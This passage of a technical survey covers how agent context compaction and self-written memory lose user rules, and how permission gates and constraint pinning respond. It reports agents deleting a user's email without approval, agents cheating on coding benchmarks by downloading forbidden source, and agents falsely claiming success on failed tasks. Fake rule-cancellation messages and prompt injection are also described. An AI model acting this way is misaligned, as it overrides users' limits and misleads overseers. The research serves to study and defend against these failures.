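The list has the opposite problem of keeping constraints after they end, because the procedure only adds entries. If Yue had reviewed the suggestions and told the agent to go ahead, the instruction to wait would have stayed on the list. An agent that waits unnecessarily does little harm, but a list that never shrinks would eventually contain conflicting rules. Removing outdated rules would require judging which instruction replaces which, and a mistaken removal would delete a safety rule.

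### Approval in the context and approval in code

For Yue's instruction to work, it had to survive compaction and the acting model then had to obey it. The extractor addresses the first requirement. So does the repair Yue's agent made afterwards, when it told her it had written the instruction into its memory file as "a hard rule". VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, recommends such files because they survive compaction, but warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and that real safety requires permission gates and restrictions on tools.

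A permission gate moves the approval rule into the program that runs the tools. The acting model can still call the delete tool, but the program blocks the call unless it has a record of the user's approval. Such a gate would have prevented every deletion in the inbox experiment, whatever the summaries contained, because the scripted user never approved any.

OpenClaw had a gate of this kind a month before the incident. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), documentation dated 20 January, a command runs on the user's machine only if the general policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, where the settings require it, the user approves. The settings are in a file on that machine and don't depend on the conversation. According to a later copy of the documentation, when a command needs approval, the program sends a request to the user's app, which shows the command,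 the folder it will run in and the agent that requested it. If nobody answers in time, the program treats the request as refused.

Yue's settings aren't public, but her agent's commands evidently ran without her approval. The May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* states that commands on the user's machine run without approval prompts by default, and labels this setting "YOLO".

The table shows what the gate would do about the failures described above if a user had set it to ask every time.

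| Failure | Does the gate prevent harm? |
|---|---|
| The summary loses the instruction to wait | Yes |
| The acting model ignores the instruction or invents an approval | Yes |
| The agent acts while the user is away | Yes, because the request expires |
| The summary wrongly lists an email as unwanted | Only if the user notices |
| One command deletes hundreds of emails | Only if the user understands the command |
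| The agent deletes through a tool that the gate doesn't cover | No |

The gate guarantees that someone agreed to the command, but not that the command was a good idea. Yue's agent used a loop to clear everything old, and a request to approve that loop would have shown her a few lines of code, with no list of the emails it would remove. A user who sees dozens of such requests may also start approving them without reading them. Permitting certain commands in advance reduces the number of requests but may also let harmful commands through. If Yue had permitted the whole Gmail program so that the agent could search her mail, the same permission might have covered deletion.

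The June edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes further limits. The gate reduces the risk of accidental commands, but it doesn't separate one user's permissions from another's, and an approved command can still change files. Approval applies to the exact command and folder. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to check that the script hasn't changed since approval, but it can't follow every way one program loads another.

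An approval step in the delete tool could avoid some of these problems. In the inbox experiment, each call to that tool named a single email, so a program could collect the proposed deletions, show the user their senders and subjects, and delete only the ones she selected. The model would still choose what to suggest, and a bad summary could make those suggestions worse, but Yue would have seen a list of the emails before any were deleted.

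## Long coding tasks and the choice of summarising model

A coding agent may compact its context dozens of times in one task. Each summary has to preserve the state of the work and the rules for doing it, and developers often use a cheaper model to write the summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how a cheaper summariser affects the quality of the work. They also counted how many rules disappear from the summaries, a loss that scores on such tasks don't reveal.

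### A cheaper summariser

Salle and colleagues ran several acting models in the open-source coding agent OpenCode. One of their tests was PaperBench, in which an agent reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce its results. The score is the weighted share of grading criteria the code meets. OpenCode compacted the context whenever it reached 160,000 tokens, and either the acting model or Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summary.

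Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as well with Haiku's summaries as with its own. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 with Haiku's summaries, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because the test used three papers, with about two runs each.

The researchers suggest that Opus may cope better with Haiku's summaries because Anthropic makes both models. The number of summaries could also matter. When the models wrote their own summaries at this threshold, Opus compacted about 5 times per run on average, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the two OpenAI models probably depended on many more of Haiku's summaries.

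Other changes to compaction also hurt some models and not others. Deleting older reasoning before summarising lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 as well, but had no such effect on Opus or GPT-5.3-Codex. Saving the full history to a file lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score to about 0.24, even though the summary gave the file's location. No method clearly beat the default, in which the acting model summarises its own work. A developer who tests a summariser with one acting model can't assume it will work with another.

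The summariser made no significant difference on ProgramBench, where an agent receives a working program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Salle and colleagues think this is because nearly everything the agent needs is in its files. After compaction, it can reread the code it has written.

Compaction did more damage in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which uses only tasks that an agent had completed without it. Agents completed 68.5% of these tasks with the best summariser and 56.7% on average. Some of the loss may be chance, since an agent can fail a task it has completed before. But strong and weak summarisers led to the same kinds of error, such as ending the work too early or losing track of something the agent had already found. Agents failed 7.3% of coding tasks, 15.2% of search tasks and 32.0% of workspace tasks with every one of the four best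 summarisers. The low figure for coding fits the idea that saved files help an agent recover.

The acting model also affects how much compaction helps or hurts. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one data-analysis benchmark by 6.4 points. But among agents that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%. Runs with compaction made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many model calls, which could offset some of the savings from a cheaper summariser.

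### Rules that disappear round by round

ProgramBench gives the agent three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They appear only in the first message, so after compaction the agent sees them only if the summary repeats them. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the summariser was instructed to include constraints that should persist.

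| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Part of the rise over successive rounds may come from the mix of models, because the two OpenAI models compact most often and so account for most of the later summaries. Repeated compaction also contributes directly, because the summariser works from the previous summary, and a rule missing from it stays missing unless someone restates it.

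Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules each summary contained. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing Sonnet's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, Sonnet had counted a rule as present when the researcher had not, so the summaries may have lost slightly more rules than Sonnet's verdicts indicate.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer found a similar decline in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026). According to *What Compaction Destroys*, a summary of their paper by the training site DAIR.AI Academy, they used 20 configurations of production agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the compaction function in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, kept 53% of safety rules after one round and 10% after five. If every round had kept 53% of what remained, only about 4% would have survived:

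$$0.53^5 \approx 0.04$$

The later rounds must therefore have kept about 66% each. Perhaps the rules that survived the first round were more prominent, so a summariser was likely to keep them again.

The proposed remedy is to classify each line of the stored text by type and treat each type differently, so that a safety rule keeps its exact wording while a log of past events is shortened. This kept 96% of the rules over five rounds.

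Another way to avoid summarising old summaries is to summarise only the work since the last compaction, as *CliffCompaction* (2026) does. This prevents errors from building up from one summary to the next. However, the method drops older summaries, so a rule from the start of a long task would disappear at the second compaction unless the agent had repeated it or the program kept it elsewhere.

### What summaries of real sessions lose

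Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a second step checked whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries kept 81%, but the losses depended heavily on the kind of constraint.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning when the file is too large | 6.2% |
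| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch the login code | 36.8% |

Work on a requested feature usually leaves evidence in the files, so an agent that forgets the request may still find the half-built feature. Obeying an instruction to leave the login code alone leaves no such evidence. Yue's instruction to wait for approval was a process instruction, one of the two kinds that summaries lost most often.

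The judging method may exaggerate the difference. The judge counted a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, and an ordinary progress report on a feature often implies the requirement behind it. A second judge from a different company put the overall loss at 24.5%, compared with the first judge's 19%, but also found that feature requirements survived best.

### Whether missing rules led to cheating

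Some agents broke ProgramBench's rules, for example by downloading the original source code. Salle and colleagues caution that this cheating began before the first compaction, so rules missing from the summaries can't explain why it started. Their breakdown by model supports this for Opus but not for the other two models.

| Model | First violation before any compaction | After, with the rule in the latest summary | After, with the rule missing |
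|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 runs | 0 runs | 1 run |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 run | 0 runs | 9 runs |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 runs | 3 runs | 6 runs |

The table leaves out one run per model that the researchers couldn't classify. It also doesn't show that missing rules caused the later violations, because summaries by the two OpenAI models usually lacked most of the rules, whether or not the agent went on to cheat.

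A better comparison uses only runs with no violation before the first compaction. In these runs, agents broke a rule missing from the summary before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a rule the summary still stated. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 lost constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences are in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

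Rule violations can still make a benchmark score misleading. Across ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, a test of training small models, average scores hardly changed with the number of compactions. When the researchers scored every rule-breaking run as zero, runs with 32 or more compactions averaged 0.28 below the task mean, compared with 0.03 below it for runs with none. Longer runs have more compactions and more opportunities to cheat, so this difference doesn't show that compaction caused the cheating.

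### Crossing summarisers with acting models

A missing rule can do harm only if the agent later has a reason to break it, which seldom happened in those coding tasks. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested scenarios where the agent does have a reason. Each scenario starts with a rule, followed by a long stretch of unrelated work. The history is then compacted, and the agent is asked to do something the rule forbids. For instance, a company allows email only to internal addresses, and a user asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Ordinary code rather than an LLM judge checks the resulting tool call, so judge errors don't affect the violation rate.

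None of the seven models broke a rule when the full history was in context. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of trials. In a separate test with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, a summary that omitted the rule led to violations in 60% of trials. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the omission caused the violations.

Chen then had each of three models write summaries for itself and for the other two. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule in 15 trials of each combination.

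| Summariser | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Average | 55% | 38% | 29% | |

The choice of summariser affects violations more than the choice of acting model, but both matter. Average violation rates range from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across acting models. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of trials and Claude in 33%. These results contradict Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the acting model.

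A developer can't choose a summariser by its general ability, because Claude's summaries led to far more violations than GLM's. GLM's advantage doesn't hold in every program either. With LangMem's standard summarising component, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 70% of 20 trials. The prompt and the permitted length also affect what a summary keeps. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The main tests used deliberately tight limits, so allowing longer summaries would probably lead to fewer violations.

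Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Models often refuse to break those general norms even without a written rule. A test that checks only for obviously dangerous actions could therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

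Hostile text in material the agent reads can also bias a summary towards leaving a rule out.

### Putting the rules back word for word

In Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, the program, not the summariser, preserves the rules. It stores their exact wording, inserts it after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains the rules. This added about 47 tokens per compaction, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Violations fell to zero for all seven models.

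The agents completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule appeared only in the full history, so pinning didn't make them refuse legitimate requests.

Chen reports two main weaknesses. First, the program needs a rule it can quote, so pinning can't protect an expectation the user never put into words. Second, the acting model may believe a false message that the operator has cancelled the rule. Such messages led to violations in 17% of trials, and in 10% when the pinned text stated that nothing in the conversation could override it. Chen argues that rule changes need to come through a trusted channel outside the text the model reads. A permission gate that records approvals in code has such a channel.

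The zero rate may not hold in longer tasks. Each of Chen's scenarios ends with a single tool call, while the simulated inbox agent kept working after compaction and sometimes deleted email even when the user had restated the instruction. Each scenario also contains one clearly stated policy, so the tests provide little evidence of how well a program can find rules in ordinary conversation, which Wang and colleagues built their extractor to do.

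A simpler option is to keep the user's original request. *AutoCompact* (2026), a method that trains coding agents to choose when to compact, leaves the original task text unchanged and summarises what follows. This would preserve all three ProgramBench rules without a model having to recognise them, but it wouldn't protect rules the user adds later.

### Why retention ranges from 17% to 81%

The studies' retention figures seem to conflict, but they describe different models, histories and rules.

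| Constraints tested | Summariser | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| All constraints in real coding sessions | Claude Code | 81% |
| Process instructions and scope exclusions in those sessions | Claude Code | About 64% |
| Safety rules from agent configurations, one round | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 53% |
| ProgramBench rules, average over all rounds | Opus 4.6 | 83% |
| ProgramBench rules, average over all rounds | GPT-5.3-Codex | 9% |
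| Constraints in real GitHub issues | Best method tested | 28.6% |
| Constraints added to constructed histories (ConPact) | Average of eight methods | 17% |

The choice of summarising model is the best-supported explanation for the differences in how many rules were kept. On ProgramBench, Opus and GPT-5.3-Codex had the same rules and summarising prompt, yet one kept 83% of the rules and the other kept 9%. Most of the methods behind ConPact's 17% average were weaker than the summariser that Claude Code users had.

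The kind of constraint also matters. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements, which summaries usually keep, while ConPact tests only side constraints. Counting only side constraints lowers the figure for real sessions from 81% to about 64%, not far from the 53% for safety rules. The judge for the real sessions also accepted constraints that a summary only implied, whereas Wang and colleagues told their judge to look strictly for a stated instruction.

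ConPact's stitched chats may lower its average, but stitching can't explain most of the gap. Retention was also low for the 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, which came with unstitched records of agents working on those issues.

Repetition helps some constraints survive in real work. In some of the GitHub records, the agent restated the constraint as it worked, so keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of these constraints, compared with at most 0.4% in the constructed histories. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), summarisers tend to overemphasise repeated passages whether or not they matter. ConPact's main test states each rule only once, at the start of the history, which puts it at a disadvantage against material that the agent keeps repeating.

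The length of the history also matters, since ConPact's summaries kept fewer constraints as the histories grew. Heavy compression loses ordinary facts too. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude compress 2,000 facts about medicines to about one thirty-seventh of their length, then asked it about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and said the rest were no longer available. Length explains the high figure in real coding sessions less well, though, because coding agents usually compact only when their context is nearly full.

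No study varied all these factors on the same sessions, so how much of the gap each one explains is unknown. Because the range is wide, developers have reason to measure retention with the model, prompt and kinds of rule they use.

### Deleting old steps instead of summarising them

Summaries can also introduce false information. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Code's summaries recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, and later sessions relied on them. A program that only deletes text can't rewrite partial output as a confirmed result.

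*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) presents Context Window Lifecycle, a program in which the acting model divides its work into labelled episodes and ordinary code decides what to delete.

1. The model marks the start and end of each episode and labels it as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them.
2. When it starts an action, it names the earlier explorations that the action depends on. When it finishes an exploration, it writes a short description of what it learned.
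3. If the context exceeds a set limit, 80,000 tokens in the main tests, the program selects the oldest finished action. If none is left, it selects the oldest finished exploration.
4. The program removes parts of that episode in stages, such as search results first and smaller tool results later, and stops as soon as the context fits.

The program deletes actions first because their effects remain in the files. It keeps an exploration for as long as any action that depends on it is still in the context, so the agent doesn't see a decision without the information behind it. It never deletes the opening prompt or anything the user wrote, so ProgramBench's rules and Yue's instruction would have stayed in the context word for word.

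Semenov and Dorofeev had GPT-5.4 work through all 89 tasks of a command-line benchmark in one session, which used more than 80 million tokens. It completed 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. On three other benchmarks, the results differed by at most 3 percentage points. This shows that a very long session needn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that deletion beats summarising, because the fresh sessions needed no compaction. The tasks in the main test were also independent, so forgetting an earlier one did little harm.

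The direct comparison with summarising is much smaller, with one run of each method on three software projects. Deletion cost 23% less. In the Linux kernel project, the summary left out details of the first change that were needed for the second, so the agent had to look them up again. The agent that used deletion still had those details, but it got stuck on a later step until a person helped.

Deletion also depends on the acting model's labels. If the model fails to name a dependency, the program may remove information the model still needs. The model's descriptions of its explorations are also short summaries and could contain errors. With a limit of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to re-examine code.

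Semenov and Dorofeev did not test whether agents follow the rules that the program keeps. The program would give no special protection to a rule in a policy document that the agent opened with a tool, because the rule isn't in a user message. Even a rule in a user message may be far from the latest request. In ConPact, the model followed rules far more reliably when they came after a summary than when they were somewhere in a full history. A program that deletes old steps could therefore repeat the user's rules at the end of the context.

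## Agents that learn from their own summaries of past attempts

Besides compacting work in progress, an agent can turn a finished attempt into a short lesson and read it before a similar task. A judge first decides whether the attempt succeeded, and a summariser then explains why. A mistake by either can lead the agent to repeat a failure or avoid a method that works.

### The loop in ReasoningBank

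*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds such a loop for agents that browse websites and fix software. The memory store starts empty, and each task goes through five steps.

1. The program compares the new task's embedding with those of past tasks. It adds the lessons from the most similar one to the acting model's instructions.
2. The acting model attempts the task. Its prompt tells it to discuss at each step whether to use each lesson.
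3. A judge reads the request, the agent's actions, the final web page and the agent's reply, then labels the attempt a success or a failure.
4. A summariser writes up to three lessons. After a success they explain what worked, and after a failure they explain what went wrong and how to prevent it.
5. The program adds the lessons to the store. It never merges or deletes any.

In one example, a user asks an agent when she made her first purchase on a shop's website. Without memory, the agent looks only at recent orders and gives the wrong date. With a lesson from an earlier task, it opens the full order history and finds the correct date.

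One model acts, judges and summarises, using a different prompt for each role. It has no answer key, so the judge's label is the only sign of whether an attempt worked. The program stores the full record of each attempt along with the lessons from the summaries, but the model sees only the lessons when it acts.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, the lessons raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the shopping tasks, lessons from successes alone gave 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised this to 49.7%. When the program retrieved lessons from four past tasks instead of one, the success rate fell to 44.4%, still above the 39.0% without memory.

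### What happens when the judge is wrong

The judge's label matched the benchmark's own result on 72.7% of the shopping tasks. To test how much judge accuracy mattered, Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly reversing a fixed share of the benchmark's results. Agents did about equally well with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and best with a perfect one. Yan and Lee (2026) describe the system as "quite robust against judgment noise" in a Google post, *ReasoningBank*.

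This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test on 187 tasks, where chance alone can move the success rate by several points. The simulated errors are also random, as in Vinayaka's main experiment. A real judge that always accepts the same kind of incomplete purchase will repeatedly produce the same wrong lesson, while random errors are more likely to contradict one another.

A wrong label may also not affect the lessons much. "Open the full order history" is good advice whether the attempt succeeded or failed. A wrong label would probably do more harm to a lesson about which payment method to use.

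### How often judges mislabel attempts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests such judges more broadly. It compares 12 LLM judges with expert labels on 1,302 attempts by web agents. The table shows the benchmarks' own fixed rules and four of the judges, all of which read the final page as text.

| Judge | Share of its "success" labels that were right | Share of real successes it recognised |
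|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

The first column is precision and the second is recall. No LLM judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each one called successes had failed. The rules were stricter but missed many successes. One rejected a correct answer because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the name of a national park. Ouyang and colleagues measured their judge against rules of this kind, so some of the judgments they counted as errors may have been correct.

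Judges often accepted what the agent wrote about its own work. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim.

Newer judges make different mistakes. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus and Haiku models had a precision of 77% to 89% on web-agent attempts, but recognised only 35% to 65% of the successes. These judges return a probability, and the figures count anything above 0.5 as a success. A lower threshold could recover more successes, but would also accept more failures as successes.

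ReasoningBank learns from failures as well as successes, so it matters when the judge labels a success as a failure. Suppose that half of 100 attempts succeed and that the judge has 80% precision and 50% recall. It labels about 31 attempts as successes, and about 6 of these actually failed. It labels the other 69 as failures, although 25 of them succeeded. More than a third of the lessons about failure would then come from attempts that succeeded, and might warn the agent against something that worked. A system that learns only from successes would lose those 25 attempts but wouldn't draw false warnings from them.

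Judges can also miss harm done along the way, so a success label is weak evidence that an attempt is safe to imitate. An agent that buys the right product and three others has technically completed the task, but a lesson based on that attempt could teach it to overspend. Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to flag attempts with such side effects, and only about 7% of its flags were right. The specialised decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* also did poorly on side effects, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 6.5% and 35.3%.

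The hardest cases are failures that the agent reports as successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 attempts at customer-service tasks. Where only the agent could change records, agents ended 45% to 48% of failed attempts by falsely claiming success. Five judges with five kinds of prompt never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 (0.5 is chance) at detecting these false claims, because they relied on confident closing language. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83, but it has to learn from labelled examples, and Advani recommends it only for choosing which attempts to examine further.

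### Lessons that lose their conditions

Even a correct label doesn't guarantee a good lesson. Many systems also rewrite old lessons as new attempts come in, and each rewrite can damage them, much as repeated compaction removes rules. Zhang tested this in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, using correct solutions to rule out mistakes in the attempts as the cause.

GPT-5.4 could solve 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles with hidden rules, every time without memory. Zhang passed the correct solutions to the same puzzles through a summariser that kept rewriting its lessons. With the resulting memory, GPT-5.4 solved only about half of them. (Zhang gives 54% both as the share it now failed and as the share it still solved.)

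A second experiment used 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments. "Fresh" memory held lessons drawn only from the current task's attempts, while "cumulative" memory combined these lessons with those from all earlier tasks. Over the whole sequence, the agent scored 203 points more with fresh memory than with cumulative memory, or about 13.5 points more per task. Overly general lessons built up about five times as fast in cumulative memory, as judged by an LLM.

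One of these lessons read, "Using a lighter, fire source, or oven MAY BE NECESSARY", and covered every task that involves a change of state. This is true of melting and boiling, but freezing requires cooling. The summariser had dropped the condition that made the lesson useful. The same thing happened within a single kind of puzzle, where the task was to recolour the largest object. The first version of the lesson was to compare the objects by size. After 49 rewrites, it mentioned only some numeric attribute, without specifying which one.

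Zhang argues that the lessons drift towards generic advice because each rewrite uses the previous one as its source. Specific details are most likely to disappear because they are hard to predict from the rest of the text. The same attempts also produced better lessons when the summariser received them in batches of similar tasks than when it received them one by one, as it would in a deployed agent.

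Zhang also let the model decide whether to keep, delete or summarise each attempt, and it kept mostly raw attempts. The acting model did nearly as well with only the raw attempts as with both raw attempts and lessons. With only lessons, it never did better than with no memory.

Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, found that lessons worked better than raw records of past attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, the success rate was 48.8% with lessons and 42.1% with a method that retrieved raw records. But their method, ReasoningBank, never rewrites a lesson, so it avoids the main cause of damage in Zhang's tests. The raw records in the WebArena comparison also came only from attempts labelled as successes. The tasks also differed, and a full solution to a grid puzzle is probably easier to reuse than a long record of clicks on a website. Both results fit the view that lessons are useful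 as long as the summariser doesn't keep rewriting them.

### When an agent's own errors die out

An agent that adds lessons without rewriting them can still spread errors. If it reads a false record, it may write its conclusion back as a new record, making the falsehood more likely to be retrieved again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied this loop with facts instead of lessons. Their agent retrieves a few records at random, answers a question and adds its answer to the store. Records are never deleted, so errors can only be diluted.

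Let $n$ be the number of records, $f$ the share that are false, and $G(f)$ the probability that the agent's next record is false. Adding one record changes the false share, on average, by

$$\Delta f = \frac{G(f) - f}{n+1}$$

Errors therefore die out if the share of falsehoods in what the agent writes is lower than the share already in the store, and spread if it is higher.

What decides this is how readily the model copies a false record. Suppose errors are rare and the agent retrieves $k$ records. The chance that one of them is false is about $kf$. If the agent then repeats the falsehood with probability $\gamma$, and otherwise answers correctly, $G(f)$ is about $kf\gamma$. This exceeds $f$ when

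$$\gamma > \frac{1}{k}$$

With five records, for instance, a rare error spreads if the agent copies it more than 20% of the time when the other four records are true. Chen and colleagues use the same threshold, $1/k$ for $k$ records. Comparing the measured copying probability with this threshold correctly predicted whether errors would spread or shrink in 353 of 360 runs on real facts.

Models are more likely to copy false records when they see more of them, so a store tends to end up either mostly clean or mostly false. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, only 3.6% ended with between 31% and 51% false, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. An average error rate across runs would therefore describe few of them well.

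Stronger models didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues had predicted that errors would take over in fewer than half of the runs with frontier models, but they did so in 85%, including all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prior knowledge made models less likely to repeat errors. When every retrieved record was false, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for facts where that knowledge was weakest and 41% where it was strongest. A user's address or a company's refund rules are presumably closer to the first group, since the model has no prior knowledge of them.

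Adding verified records made errors less likely to take over, and the timing mattered more than the number of records. In the first test, errors took over in 47% of runs without verified records, and in 20% to 40% of runs with a fixed number of them, depending on when they were added. Whether errors would take over was largely determined within the first few steps, so if only some of an agent's records can be checked, it is probably best to check the earliest ones.

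Some common safeguards failed. A gate that admitted new records only if they were consistent with the store made the problem worse, because most records already in the store were false. The share of false records rose to 99.3% for every model. Labelling records with their source helped only if the labels were related to whether the records were true.

These results apply to random retrieval. When Chen and colleagues ranked records by embedding similarity, as ReasoningBank does, the takeover rate changed by 50 percentage points. Lessons also differ from facts because the acting model can try a lesson and get feedback when it fails. The threshold therefore helps explain why errors persist, but a developer can't use it to predict how a particular agent's lessons will affect it.

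### Linking lessons to evidence

An agent that can check a lesson against the attempt it came from may catch an error before repeating it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, by Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), presents WikiTrace, a memory system built for this purpose.

WikiTrace stores each attempt in three linked layers. The bottom layer is the unchanged record of every action and result. The middle layer is a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and the top layer contains up to three short lessons. Each lesson includes what to do, when it applies, its source attempt and whether that attempt succeeded. The system processes each attempt separately and never rewrites a lesson, so lessons may contradict one another.

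At the start of a task, the acting model receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past tasks. Its prompt tells it to open the original record if a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson, and again whenever an action fails. The records are read-only files that the agent can search.

Lee and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks, including household tasks, science experiments and online retail. They compared it with a version that had the same lessons but no links between them. They counted how many tasks memory helped the agent solve and how many it made the agent fail. Some of these changes happen by chance, so they ran the agent again without memory as a baseline.

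| Memory | Average score | New tasks solved, above baseline | Previously solved tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 0 points | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 27 points | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to records | 90.2 | 35 points | 4.5% |

Most of the improvement in the average score came from the lessons, but the links added 3.2 points and reduced the failures. They also raised the cost per task by 17%. The agent with links had a different prompt as well as access to the records. Even in runs where it never opened a record, it did better than with lessons alone and reported using fewer lessons, so the prompt may have made it more selective.

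The agent opened records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. When it opened a record because of a failed action, an obstacle or a doubt about a lesson, its lead over lessons alone was 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. The agent chose when to read the records, so these differences aren't purely the effect of reading them.

Lee and colleagues also looked at tasks that the agent had solved three times without memory but then failed with it. Across all the memory methods, an LLM judge traced 52% of these failures to a lesson the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. One wrong lesson was that a household task was complete once an object was next to a lit lamp. The original record contradicted this, but an agent with only the lesson couldn't have known that. Such errors can arise even from correctly labelled attempts, because a single label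 doesn't show which of many actions caused the result.

Lessons from failures were the riskiest. When Lee and colleagues built the memory only from failed attempts, agents given only the lessons failed 9.3% of the crafting tasks and 9.4% of the science tasks they could otherwise solve. Adding links reduced these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%.

In the same study, ReasoningBank averaged 81.7, only slightly better than no memory, and did worse on four of the eight sets. Lee and colleagues had adapted it to a fixed collection of past attempts, so the result doesn't directly test its original loop. *EvoAgentBench*, which tests whether agents transfer abilities between tasks, likewise found that no automatic method tested helped in every setting, although curated lessons transferred reliably between models.

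WikiTrace built its memory once, before the test tasks began, so its results don't show whether links stop errors from spreading when an agent keeps adding lessons from its own work. The agent also has to decide to follow a link, and it may see no reason to do so when a wrong lesson seems plausible.

### Separating the attempt from the verification

Another approach is to check lessons before storing them. In ReasoningBank, the model that attempts a task also judges whether it succeeded, even if it misunderstood the task. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly tried to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate. The airline didn't accept certificates for existing bookings, but the attempt looked reasonable to the agent, which could then store it as a success and repeat it next time.

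In a system called EDV, several different models attempt the same task, and another model compares their attempts and writes candidate lessons. The models that made the attempts then vote on each lesson. If all of them approve, the lesson enters a shared memory. If only some approve, it goes into the private memories of those models. If none approve, EDV discards it.

Zhu and colleagues report that, on three benchmarks, EDV outperformed the systems they compared it with. The vote may not account for all of the improvement, because the summariser also receives several attempts and can identify where they diverged.

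A unanimous vote can't catch an error that all the models share, and the studies of correlated judges found that such errors are common. EDV's private memories are another weakness, because a model that wrongly approves a lesson may keep it even when the others reject it.

Where possible, a check that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the attempt avoids this problem. In the flight example, ordinary code could look up the booking, detect that it hadn't changed, and label the attempt a failure regardless of what the agent claimed. A model would still have to work out that the certificate was the reason.

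## The Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL, which let a model read without letting it act

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives the user's request and the outside text as one stream of tokens, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it follow only the request.

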